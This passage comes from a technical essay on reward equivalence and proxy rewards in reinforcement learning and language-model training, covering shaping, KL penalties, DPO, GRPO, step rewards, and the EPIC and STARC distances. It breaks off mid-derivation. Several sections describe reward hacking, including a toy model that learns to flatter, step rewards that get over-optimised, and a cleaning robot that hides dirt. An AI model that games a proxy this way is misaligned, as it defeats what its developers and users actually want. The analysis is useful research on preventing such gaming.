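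Later work builds on the method. *oIRL* (2020) combines it with options (actions that extend over several steps) and reports rewards that generalise in complex transfer tasks. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) adds a penalty meant to make the learned reward causally invariant. In five simulated robot tasks with altered dynamics, new agents trained for a million steps on rewards learned with the penalty did better under the true reward than agents trained on rewards learned without it. This is evidence that the agents learned better policies, but a reward can produce a good policy and still rank other policies wrongly.

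### Checking a proxy in a simulator

A developer who knows how a proxy differs from the true reward can work out which changes it will survive:

| Difference from the true reward | New transition probabilities | New discount factor | Episodes that can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Constant shift | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Shaping on transitions | Safe | Unsafe unless recalculated | Safe if the potential is 0 at every ending |
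| Shaping on states and actions | Unsafe | Unsafe unless recalculated | Safe if the potential is 0 at every ending |
| Successor redistribution | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |

To get this knowledge, a developer has to inspect the rewards for individual transitions or vary the simulator. Redistribution leaves every policy's value in the original simulator unchanged, so even exact measurements of those values wouldn't reveal it. With the sticking door, a redistribution that averages to zero at both 80 and 90 percent must be zero for both outcomes, so two simulators are enough to expose any nonzero redistribution. An action with m possible outcomes needs m simulators whose outcome probabilities are linearly independent.

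A proxy tested in a deterministic simulator needs the most checking when the environment changes. Each action in the simulator has only one possible outcome, so the proxy can assign any reward to other outcomes without changing the test results. If a real robot slips or a real door sticks, some of those untested rewards start to matter.

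## Do equivalent rewards train a system to the same behaviour?

Two equivalent rewards rank every pair of policies the same way. Training, however, adjusts one policy a little at a time from limited experience, rather than comparing finished policies, and it may stop early. Jenner and Gleave point out that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to optimise, so a learning algorithm may arrive at different policies under two equivalent rewards.

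Equivalent rewards would train an idealised learner in almost the same way. Suppose that whenever one reward gives a policy the value J, the other gives it aJ + b, with a > 0. The same small change to a policy then raises both values fastest, so a learner that always made exactly that change would pass through the same policies under either reward, but a times as fast under the second. Equivalent rewards can have different effects on real learners, which work from estimates, begin with a guess, and often rescale the reward or combine it with a penalty.

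### Shaping as a head start

Q-learning, a standard method for small environments, keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes a in s, receives the reward r and arrives in s′, it adds this correction to Q(s, a):

η · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

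Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping changes only the estimates a learner starts with. A learner that receives shaping rewards with potential Φ makes the same corrections as one without shaping whose initial estimates for each state s are higher by Φ(s).

In the kitchen example, the advance payment is the true reward shaped with a potential of 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. Let one robot learn from the advance payment with all estimates starting at 0, and another from the true reward with both kitchen estimates starting at 10. The learning rate is 0.5. The table follows three moves, and each cell gives the new estimate for the move just made:

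| Move | Advance payment, kitchen starts at 0 | True reward, kitchen starts at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross to kitchen | 0 + 0.5 · (9 + 0 − 0) = 4.5 | 0 + 0.5 · (0 + 9 − 0) = 4.5 |
| Stay in kitchen | 0 + 0.5 · (0 + 0 − 0) = 0 | 10 + 0.5 · (1 + 9 − 10) = 10 |
| Cross to hall | 0 + 0.5 · (−9 + 4.05 − 0) = −2.475 | 10 + 0.5 · (1 + 4.05 − 10) = 7.525 |

The two learners' estimates match in the hall and always differ by 10 in the kitchen. In general, the shaped learner receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as part of its reward. The other learner's correction includes the same amount, because its higher estimates for the next state add γΦ(s′) and the higher current estimate it subtracts removes Φ(s). Both learners therefore make equal corrections, and the difference between their estimates never changes.

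The gap is also the same for every action in a state. The usual ways of choosing actions, such as taking the one with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates. Given the same experience, both robots therefore choose each action with the same probability.

Wiewiora concluded that in an environment with discrete states, a designer could set the initial estimates instead of changing the reward. He also warned that a bad potential can slow learning. If the initial estimates are too low, the time an agent takes to find a goal may grow exponentially with the size of the environment. In deterministic environments, optimistic estimates keep that time polynomial.

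The exact correspondence requires a table of estimates and identical experience, conditions that *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls unrealistically strict. A neural network doesn't have a separate entry for each state that can be filled in, so shaping is often the easier way to give it a hint.

### How much a constant can matter

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested how much the starting point affects learning. A Q-learning agent had to cross a square grid to the opposite corner, where it received a reward of 1. It had at most 250 steps per episode, a discount factor of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1, and it took a random action 5 percent of the time. The potential rose as the agent got closer to the goal, so it ranked every position correctly.

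They started all the estimates at −1, 0 or 1, and added various constants to the potential everywhere except where an episode ends. Such a constant raises or lowers the value of every policy equally, so all the resulting rewards were equivalent. But for each starting estimate, only one of the constants they tried led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps, averaged over five runs. With the others, the agent's performance didn't improve.

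Wiewiora's result explains which constant works, because it shows that the agent behaves as if its estimates started at the initial estimate plus the potential. With an initial estimate of 1, the best constant to add to the potential is −1, which cancels the initial estimate and leaves the original potential. If the constant is too large, the agent finds every untried action attractive and has to test them all, and if it is too small, the agent settles on whatever it tried first.

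When the agent instead received −1 for every step, the best constant still helped, but some runs never converged. The constant made the potential strongly negative, so the agent received a large shaping reward whenever an episode ended, even if it had run out of time. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. The shaping reward doesn't make that behaviour optimal, but an agent with limited experience can mistake it for the best available.

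These failures are not reward hacking, because an agent that fails to reach the goal also scores badly under the shaped reward.

### One prompt and one response

Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning on its responses to prompts. This is a one-step problem if we treat the prompt x as the starting state and the whole response y as a single action that ends the episode.

Suppose two rewards differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). This difference is a shaping term. Set the potential to −f(x) at the prompt and 0 at the end, and shaping adds

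γ · 0 − (−f(x)) = f(x)

A reward that gives 100 extra points to every answer about cooking, good or bad, therefore orders all policies as before.

Developers rarely maximise the reward alone. They usually start from a reference model, which has already learned to write reasonable responses, and charge the new model for drifting away from it. For each prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

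where the sum runs over all responses. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the two models agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the size of the charge.

We can find the best policy by writing down a candidate:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

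r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

If we put this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, leaving β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is smallest only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy.

Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so π\* stays the same. Doubling the reward changes π\*, even though the doubled reward is equivalent to the original. Since exp(2r/β) = exp(r/(β/2)), doubling the reward has the same effect on π\* as halving β, and the model moves further from the reference.

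If the reward is correct, this drift raises the true value. If the reward is a flawed proxy, the scale can decide whether training helps or harms. Suppose a model can give an ordinary answer, a good one or a flattering one, with reference probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the proxy gives them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the best policies under the penalised objective are:

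| Proxy multiplied by | Ordinary | Good | Flattering | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.82 | −0.67 |

The proxies in the last three rows are equivalent, but training on the first produces a better model than the reference, training on the second gives no improvement, and training on the third produces a model that mostly flatters.

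### The equivalence class in direct preference optimisation

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. This class is narrower than the one used so far because it excludes scaling. They state two lemmas about rewards in the same class. The first is that, under the usual model of noisy comparisons, such rewards predict the same human choices between responses. The second is that they have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective.

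Both lemmas hold because f(x) cancels. It cancels in the choice probabilities because they depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and it cancels in π\* as shown above. Neither lemma holds if the reward is scaled, since a larger difference makes people's choices more consistent and makes the trained model drift further.

The converse of the second lemma also holds if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. The equation for r(x, y) shows that π\* determines the reward except for the term β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. A maximum-entropy demonstrator's behaviour reveals a reward in the same way.

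Rafailov and colleagues used this to skip the separate reward model. By subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward, we get a reward in the same class with the form

β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

for some policy π. Each class contains only one reward of this form. If there were two, their policies' probabilities would differ by a factor that depends only on the prompt, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, that factor must be 1. Direct preference optimisation therefore adjusts the language model until this expression predicts the human choices. The model it produces is then the optimal policy for the reward it has implicitly learned.

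The method removes an ambiguity that was harmless for training. The implicit reward can still end up in the wrong equivalence class if the human choices contain errors or the assumed noise model is wrong.

### What normalisation removes

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, adjusts the rewards before using them. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

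Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that shifting or scaling the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt has no effect, because it cancels when the average reward is subtracted. Doubling the reward also doubles the standard deviation it is divided by, so it no longer has the same effect as halving β. In the flattery example, multiplying the proxy by 4 would not affect training.

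However, GRPO rescales rewards separately for each prompt, which can change which of two policies scores higher. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and a correct answer is worth 1 for the first and 10 for the second. One model always gets the first right and gets the second right half the time, averaging 3. Another always gets the first wrong and gets the second right 70 percent of the time, averaging 3.5. If both correct answers counted as 1, the averages would be 0.75 and 0.35, and the first model would score higher. The rescaled reward is optimality-equivalent to the original because the best response to each prompt stays the same, but it is hackable because it can reverse the order of other policies. A model that can't learn the best response to every prompt may therefore improve on prompts that are worth less under the original reward.

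The weights also depend on the model's current success rate. For rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. In very large groups, an extra percentage point of success therefore counts about five times as much on a prompt with p = 0.01 as on one with p = 0.5.

Vojnovic and Yun show that with groups of two, the advantages depend only on which response scored higher. Training can therefore favour a response with a lower average reward when rewards are random. Suppose one response always earns 4, and another earns 10 with probability 0.45 and otherwise nothing. The second averages 4.5, but the first scores higher in 55 percent of their comparisons, so training favours the first. This would happen even if the developer used the true reward.

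Vojnovic and Yun also show that GRPO's final policy doesn't have the exponential form of π\*, because its penalty differs from the usual KL penalty. If developers drop the division by the standard deviation and correct the penalty, they recover the usual objective, which is sensitive to the scale of the reward.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Training can be slow even when the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to low reward variance, which means that the reward varies little among the responses the current model is likely to give to a prompt.

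Suppose a model chooses between two responses whose rewards differ by d, and gives the better one with probability p. In the standard parameterisation, the gradient of expected reward is p(1 − p)d, and the reward variance is p(1 − p)d². The gradient is therefore close to zero when the two rewards are nearly equal or when the model almost always gives the same response.

Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Dividing all rewards by 1,000 divides the variance by a million, which raises this lower bound by a factor of 100. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong but gives one good response a high reward.

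In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They used the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward, in place of human judgement. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of comparisons and made a sixth by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half the prompts. The sixth proxy still ranks all responses to the same prompt correctly. They put all the rewards on a common scale and ran each experiment three times.

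| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Five learned proxies | 0.587 to 0.660 | 0.314 to 0.630 |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 1.000 | 0.111 |
| True reward | 1.000 | 0.256 |

Training on the shrunken reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of which was built to be accurate but slow to train on.

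The shrunken reward has perfect accuracy but isn't equivalent to the true reward. It makes half the prompts almost irrelevant, so it can reverse the ranking of two policies that do well on different prompts.

But even equivalent rewards could differ in variance here. Razin and colleagues divided each reward by its standard deviation over all prompts together, which set its overall variance to about 1. The true reward's variance among responses to the same prompt was 0.256, only about a quarter of the total. Most of the rest was between prompts, which doesn't affect how the reward orders policies. Subtracting each prompt's average before rescaling would have given an equivalent reward with almost four times the variance within prompts. This choice of scaling can't explain the whole result, because the pattern persisted when they trained a smaller model and divided by the variation within prompts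 instead.

Low variance on its own only makes training less efficient, and accuracy matters more as training continues. Razin and colleagues found that the true reward stops rising sooner with a learned proxy and may then fall. A high-variance proxy can therefore be the best choice for a short run but a poor one for a long run.

### Rewards for steps of reasoning

A model that solves a mathematics problem may write hundreds of words before its answer, and a reward for the answer alone doesn't show which steps helped. Several recent methods also reward each step according to how much it changes a potential, often the estimated probability of reaching a correct answer. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) takes this approach. A step that raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7 receives a reward of 0.3, and a step that lowers it back to 0.4 receives −0.3.

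*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats such a potential only as a model of good step rewards, partly because the true probability of success is unknown. But the shaping guarantee holds for any potential that is 0 at the end, so a poor estimate of that probability may slow learning without changing the ordering of policies.

The details of some methods break the guarantee. *SHAPE* (2026) uses a discount factor that varies with the length of a reasoning segment, so its step rewards cancel only if the reward for the final answer uses the same discounting. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents its bonus for good reasoning as shaping that preserves the optimal policy. But by its own calculation, the step rewards add up to the bonus for the finished response, which depends on what the model wrote. Two correct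 answers that previously earned the same reward may therefore earn different ones.

If the steps cancelled completely, they would have no effect under ordinary GRPO. Without discounting, they would add the same total to every response to a prompt, the negative of the prompt's potential, and subtracting the group average would remove it. A method can have an effect only if the steps don't fully cancel or if it gives different parts of a response different credit.

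Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested the second option most carefully. They made 1,668 training runs on six small language models and wrote down their main hypotheses and comparisons beforehand. For their step reward, they cut each solution into six segments and had the model complete it four times from each of the five cuts. They used the share of correct completions to estimate the chance of success at each cut, then credited each segment with the change in that estimate, in addition to the usual credit for the final answer.

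On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, they compared this method with GRPO using only final answers:

| What both methods had equal amounts of | Effect of step rewards on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training updates | +1.5 |
| Generated text | −14.3 |
| Training time | −7.8 |

The extra completions used 91 percent of the generated text, so the step-reward method made only 50 updates while the simpler method made 584. Using one completion per cut instead of four reduced the deficit to 6.8 points when the methods generated equal amounts of text, and to 2.2 points when they ran for equal time. The equal-text comparison was planned, while the other two in the table were exploratory. The result depends on how much computation the method uses, so a way to estimate the chance of success with less computation could change it.

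In a separate, more worrying experiment, Singh and colleagues gave the step rewards a high weight, and the model ended 12.4 points below one trained by GRPO with final answers only, after the same number of updates. Its accuracy fell from 25 to 12 percent during training, although the updates still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy. The model drifted much further from its starting point than it did with a low weight, which Singh and colleagues consider consistent with over-optimising the step reward. They had centred and rescaled the credit within each solution, so this was no longer exact shaping and the theorem did not apply.

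The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that adding up step rewards is a primary cause of hacking when a separate model scores the steps, and warns that each shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. The warning doesn't apply to step rewards that cancel exactly, but it does apply to scores that reward every good-looking step, since a model can then get more reward by writing more of them, much as the bicycle agent got more by riding in circles.

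Singh and colleagues also had a problem with the reward for final answers. Their default checker accepted an answer whether or not the model put it in the requested box, and over time the models stopped using the box. The instructions asked for the box, but the reward was the same without it, so nothing in training kept the models using it. A stricter checker stopped the drift without lowering accuracy.

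### Learning a flawed proxy faster

The starting estimates in Q-learning, the variance of a reward and the resources that step rewards require all affect how quickly training makes progress. With an equivalent proxy, they can waste a training run but can't cause hacking. The KL penalty, per-prompt rescaling and step rewards that don't cancel change the training objective, so they can affect whether hacking occurs even when the original reward was sound.

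When a proxy is hackable, a faster learner may also find the exploit sooner. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The proxy counted the cells that looked clean to a sensor, and the true reward counted the dirt delivered to a bin. The robot could also hide dirt under a rug. Because random exploration found too little reward, Osei added potential-based shaping that guided the robot towards dirt and then to the bin.

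After 500 episodes, the robot had a proxy score of 23 out of a possible 24 and a true reward of 0. It had covered dirt twice and delivered none. Shaping didn't prevent the hack, but Osei doesn't report training a robot without shaping, so we can't tell how much it sped up the hack.

Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt or still carrying it at the end, and gave it demonstrations of honest cleaning. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei proved that in this environment the total gain in the proxy equals the true reward plus the number of penalised events. Subtracting 1 for each event would therefore have made the proxy equivalent to the true reward, apart from discounting. Osei subtracted 2, which removed the incentive to hide dirt. But it also made picking up a piece and failing to deliver it worse than leaving it on the floor, although the true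 reward is the same for both.

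## How should a nearly equivalent proxy be judged?

The strict definition does not distinguish a harmless oversight from a disaster. A task reward that ignores the noise of the kitchen door is hackable, although the reversal we found reduced the household's reward by only about 0.04. The delivery proxy that rates the railway line almost as highly as the best route is also hackable. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because a single reversal anywhere in the policy set is enough to make a proxy hackable.

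They propose two ways to relax the requirement that a proxy never reverse the true ordering of two policies. One is to ignore a reversal unless the policies' true values differ by more than some ε. The other is to count the pairs of policies that the proxy misorders, weighting each pair by how likely training is to encounter it. A complex behaviour with a high true value and a low proxy value would then get little weight, because training is unlikely to find it. They are still concerned about simple behaviours with a high true value and a low proxy value. An agent may pass through one early in training, while both values are rising, which leads developers to trust the proxy. Further training then raises the proxy value and lowers the true one.

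Counting reversals requires an assumption about which policies training encounters. In the two-state world, the proxy (4, 0) omits the smaller term of the true reward (4, 1). If we compare neighbouring policies and treat every direction in the visit counts of the two moves as equally likely, the proxy reverses 7.8 percent of the comparisons. If we instead start from the policy that acts at random and treat every direction in the action probabilities as equally likely, it reverses 5.5 percent. A learner that followed the proxy's gradient from that policy would at first encounter no reversals, because the gradients of the proxy and the true reward there are less than 10 degrees apart.

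### Ignoring small reversals

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops the first idea for models of the environment. Two models are ε-exploitable if some policy's value is more than ε above another's under one model and more than ε below it under the other. We can apply the same definition to rewards.

Let J₁ be the value under the true reward and J₂ the value under the proxy. The gap J₁(π) − J₂(π) varies between policies, and D is the difference between the largest gap and the smallest. Suppose the two rewards disagree about π and π′ by more than ε on both sides:

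J₁(π) − J₁(π′) > ε and J₂(π′) − J₂(π) > ε

Adding the two inequalities gives

[J₁(π) − J₂(π)] − [J₁(π′) − J₂(π′)] > 2ε

The left side is the difference between two gaps, so it is at most D, which means ε must be less than D/2. Therefore, no pair of policies is reversed by more than D/2 on both sides.

For (4, 1) and (4, 0), the gap is 1 for π₁₀, 0.5 for π₀₀, and 0 for π₁₁ and π₀₁. Policies that choose at random have gaps between 0 and 1, because the gap is linear in the visit counts. D is therefore 1 and the limit is 0.5, while true values range from 0 to 5. The largest actual reversal is about 0.35, which is below the limit, and is between π₁₁ and a policy that always leaves state 1 and leaves state 0 with probability 0.32. Policy π₁₁ has value 2 under both rewards, while the other policy has a true value of 2.36 and a proxy value of 1.66.

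The definition has a flaw when we use it for rewards. Suppose the proxy is the true reward multiplied by −0.001. It ranks every pair of policies the wrong way round, but its values for any two policies differ by at most 0.005, so with ε = 0.01 it still passes. Inaccurate models don't raise this problem, since the inaccurate model and the true one use the same reward. For rewards it is better to apply the tolerance only to differences in true reward, as Skalse and colleagues suggest.

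The same sum gives a limit for this version. If π′ has at least as high a proxy value as π, moving from π to π′ lowers the true value by at most D. Rescaling the proxy changes D but not the ordering of policies, so we can choose the scale that gives the smallest D. Multiplying (4, 0) by 1.125 lowers D from 1 to 0.75, and no tighter limit is possible. A policy that always leaves state 1 and leaves state 0 with probability 0.4 has a true value of 2.75 and the same value as π₁₁ under the proxy (4, 0), so moving from it to π₁₁ loses 0.75 in true value without lowering the proxy value.

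For the household that minds the noise of the door, the two rewards differ by 0.01 per crossing. The robot's discounted number of crossings is between 0 and 10, so D is 0.1. No change that raises the task return can lower the household's return by more than 0.1, out of a range of about 9. The designer doesn't need to search for reversals here, because bounding the omitted term is enough.

For models, the limit depends heavily on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most δ. With h = 1/(1 − γ), no pair of policies is reversed by more than

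h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

on both sides. If δ is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, this is about 0.83 out of a possible 10. If γ is 0.99, it is about 50 out of 100. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that some environments reach the limit exactly, so a model that is accurate to within 1 percent can still cause severe reversals over long horizons.

### Removing harmless differences before measuring

Another approach is to measure the distance between two rewards. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* gives an example in which the simplest check of a learned reward, training an agent on it and seeing what the agent does, is misleading. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the learned reward prefers A to C and C to B. The trained agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the user's worst outcome.

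The paper instead compares the rewards directly, with a measure named EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The first step removes shaping. EPIC replaces the reward for a transition from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) − (average reward on leaving s) + γ · (average reward on leaving s′) − γ · (average reward overall)

The averages are over states and actions drawn from fixed distributions that don't depend on the environment's transition probabilities. If someone shapes the reward with a potential Φ, −Φ(s) appears in both of the first two terms and cancels. The γΦ(s′) in the first term cancels against the third, and the last term removes what remains of the averages.

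The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change ρ. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

EPIC limits how much true value an agent can lose by following the proxy's best policy instead of the true reward's. The loss is at most

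16K · ‖R‖ · EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the norm of the true reward, written as a vector. K is large if the coverage distribution rarely includes transitions that either policy makes often. The limit holds for any transition probabilities if K is large enough for them. EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality, so if the true reward takes a lot of resources to evaluate, a developer can build a stand-in once, check that it is close to the original, and compare many learned rewards with the stand-in.

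Because EPIC ignores the environment, it can't treat successor redistribution as harmless, and rewards for impossible transitions can dominate the distance. In the two-state world, action 0 never leads to state 1. Suppose the true reward (4, 1) and its negative both give an extra million for moving from state 0 to state 1 under action 0. If the coverage distribution includes that transition, the correlation is almost 1 and the distance almost 0, even though the two rewards rank all policies in opposite order. The bound on the loss still holds, but ‖R‖ is now about a million, so the bound is useless for values that range from 0 to 5. Skalse and colleagues make this their main objection in *STARC*, where they argue that a loss should be compared with the range of values that policies can achieve, not with the size of the reward's entries.

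*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* points out that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where the reward may be inaccurate. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses the environment's transition probabilities when it averages. However, impossible transitions can still influence DARD. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle, whatever it does. Two rewards that are 0 on every possible transition, and therefore trivial, have a positive DARD distance because they differ on impossible transitions.

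### A distance that is zero only for equivalent rewards

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between rewards that remove the effects of both shaping and redistribution. Each distance replaces every reward with a standard representative, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution, then divides that representative by its size and measures how far apart the results are.

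One way to do the first step, Value-Adjusted Levelling or VAL, uses the state values V of any fixed policy:

R(s, a) − V(s) + γE[V(s′)]

In the two-state world, the policy that acts at random has a value under (4, 1) of 3.25 from state 0 and 1.75 from state 1. The standardised reward measures how much better or worse each action is than choosing at random. It is 4 − 3.25 + 0.5 · 1.75 = 1.625 for leaving state 0 and 1 − 1.75 + 0.5 · 3.25 = 0.875 for leaving state 1. The values for staying are the negatives of these. For the proxy (4, 0), the standardised rewards for leaving are 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing each list of four standardised rewards by its Euclidean length turns 1.625 and 0.875 into 0.62 and 0.34, and 1.5 and 0.5 into 0.67 and 0.22. The Euclidean distance between the two lists is then 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 2.

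Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards order all policies the same way. This follows from the theorem that only scaling, shaping and redistribution preserve that ordering. They also proved that, in a given environment, there are constants L and U such that, for every pair of rewards, the worst-case loss is between L and U times the distance. The worst-case loss is the most true value that an agent can lose by moving to a policy that the proxy rates at least as highly, divided by the range of true values.

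We can check this in the two-state world, where the true reward is (4, 1) and the range is 5:

| Proxy | STARC distance | Worst-case loss as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 2), equivalent | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| (1, 1) | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| (4, −1) | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| (0, 0), trivial | 1 | 1 |
| (−4, −1), opposite | 2 | 1 |

The 0.15 for (4, 0) is the earlier loss of 0.75 divided by 5. In all six rows, the loss is between half the distance and slightly more than the distance.

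Because of the lower limit, a large STARC distance guarantees that the proxy permits some move that greatly lowers the true reward. EPIC can't guarantee this in every environment. If the next state doesn't depend on the action and the reward depends only on the state, all policies are equally good. No difference between rewards can then do harm, but the EPIC distance can still be large. Skalse and colleagues also proved that all distances with both limits, including STARC, agree up to constant factors. But training may never make the harmful move that the proxy permits. The proxies (4, 0), (1, 1) and (4, −1) all share the true reward's best policy, and the STARC distance doesn't take this into account.

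### Do the distances predict losses?

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures of difference on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They calculated how closely each measure tracked the loss from following one reward's optimal policy when the other was the true reward.

| Measure | Correlation with loss |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL and ordinary straight-line distance | 0.856 |
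| STARC with VAL and sums of absolute differences | 0.873 |

Eight of the ten best measures used VAL, and the other two used a version of it that removes only shaping. The last two steps also matter, since the correlation fell to 0.052 when the researchers kept EPIC's way of removing shaping but normalised and measured distance by the largest entries. The theory guarantees limits only up to constant factors, which can hide large differences in practice.

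In large environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this for Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target:

| Reward compared with the original | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The original with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward that also pays for approaching a second target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The negative of the original | 1.71 |

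The estimates rank the four rewards as expected, but the first should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error in the first to noise, which always adds to the distance. A developer could use such estimates to choose between several learned rewards, but not to confirm that one is equivalent to the true reward, since an equivalent reward gets 0.90.

### Comparing the result with a reference policy

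Tolerances and distances cover every policy the agent could follow. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose proxies. In its traffic example, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the true reward is shorter journeys. Average speed seems a good proxy because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys.

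They therefore define a proxy relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. The first condition excludes rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward. The second sets a threshold, so a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking. They reject definitions that limit how far the proxy may be from the true reward, because in realistic cases of hacking the two can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

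They applied the definition to the traffic simulator, a simulated pandemic, blood glucose control, a language model trained on human feedback, and a small grid world. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. When they optimised the proxy, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the base policy's. In the traffic simulator, the self-driving cars can raise the average speed by blocking a slip road so nobody else can join the motorway.

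This definition can disagree with the strict one in both directions. The delivery robot's true rewards are 10 for the cycle path, 9 for the road and −100 for the railway line, and its proxy rewards for the same routes are 10, 0 and 9. If the base policy takes the cycle path on half its trips and the road on the rest, the correlation is 1. Optimising the proxy leads to the cycle path, whose true reward of 10 beats the base policy's average of 9.5, so there is no hacking under this definition, although the pair is hackable in the strict sense. If the proxy gave the railway line 11 instead of 9, the correlation would be the same, but optimising the proxy would lead to a true reward of −100 on every trip.

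Conversely, the advance payment in the kitchen example is equivalent to the true reward, and therefore unhackable, but its correlation with the true reward is −0.71 under a base policy that acts at random. This is because it gives a positive reward for entering the kitchen and a negative one for leaving, while the true reward is positive for every step that starts in the kitchen. The negative correlation means it isn't a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. They describe unhackable rewards as multiples of the true reward, which overlooks shaped versions such as this one. A designer who wants to use their test should therefore remove shaping first, as EPIC and STARC do.

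Whether a reward counts as a proxy also depends on the base policy. If the delivery robot's base policy moved 1 percent of its trips from the road to the railway line, the correlation would drop from 1 to −0.03, and the original reward would no longer count as a proxy.

### Keeping the agent close to the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a penalty for moving away from the base policy can guarantee an improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. A short calculation shows why. Shift and scale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call the results Z for the true reward and Z̃ for the proxy. We can then split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an unrelated part W, which also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

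Z̃ = rZ + √(1 − r²) · W

Under the base policy W averages zero, but training may find behaviour that raises it. How far it can rise depends on how much the visit counts change. Let μ be the share of the agent's discounted time that goes to each state and action. The χ² divergence between the new policy and the base policy is

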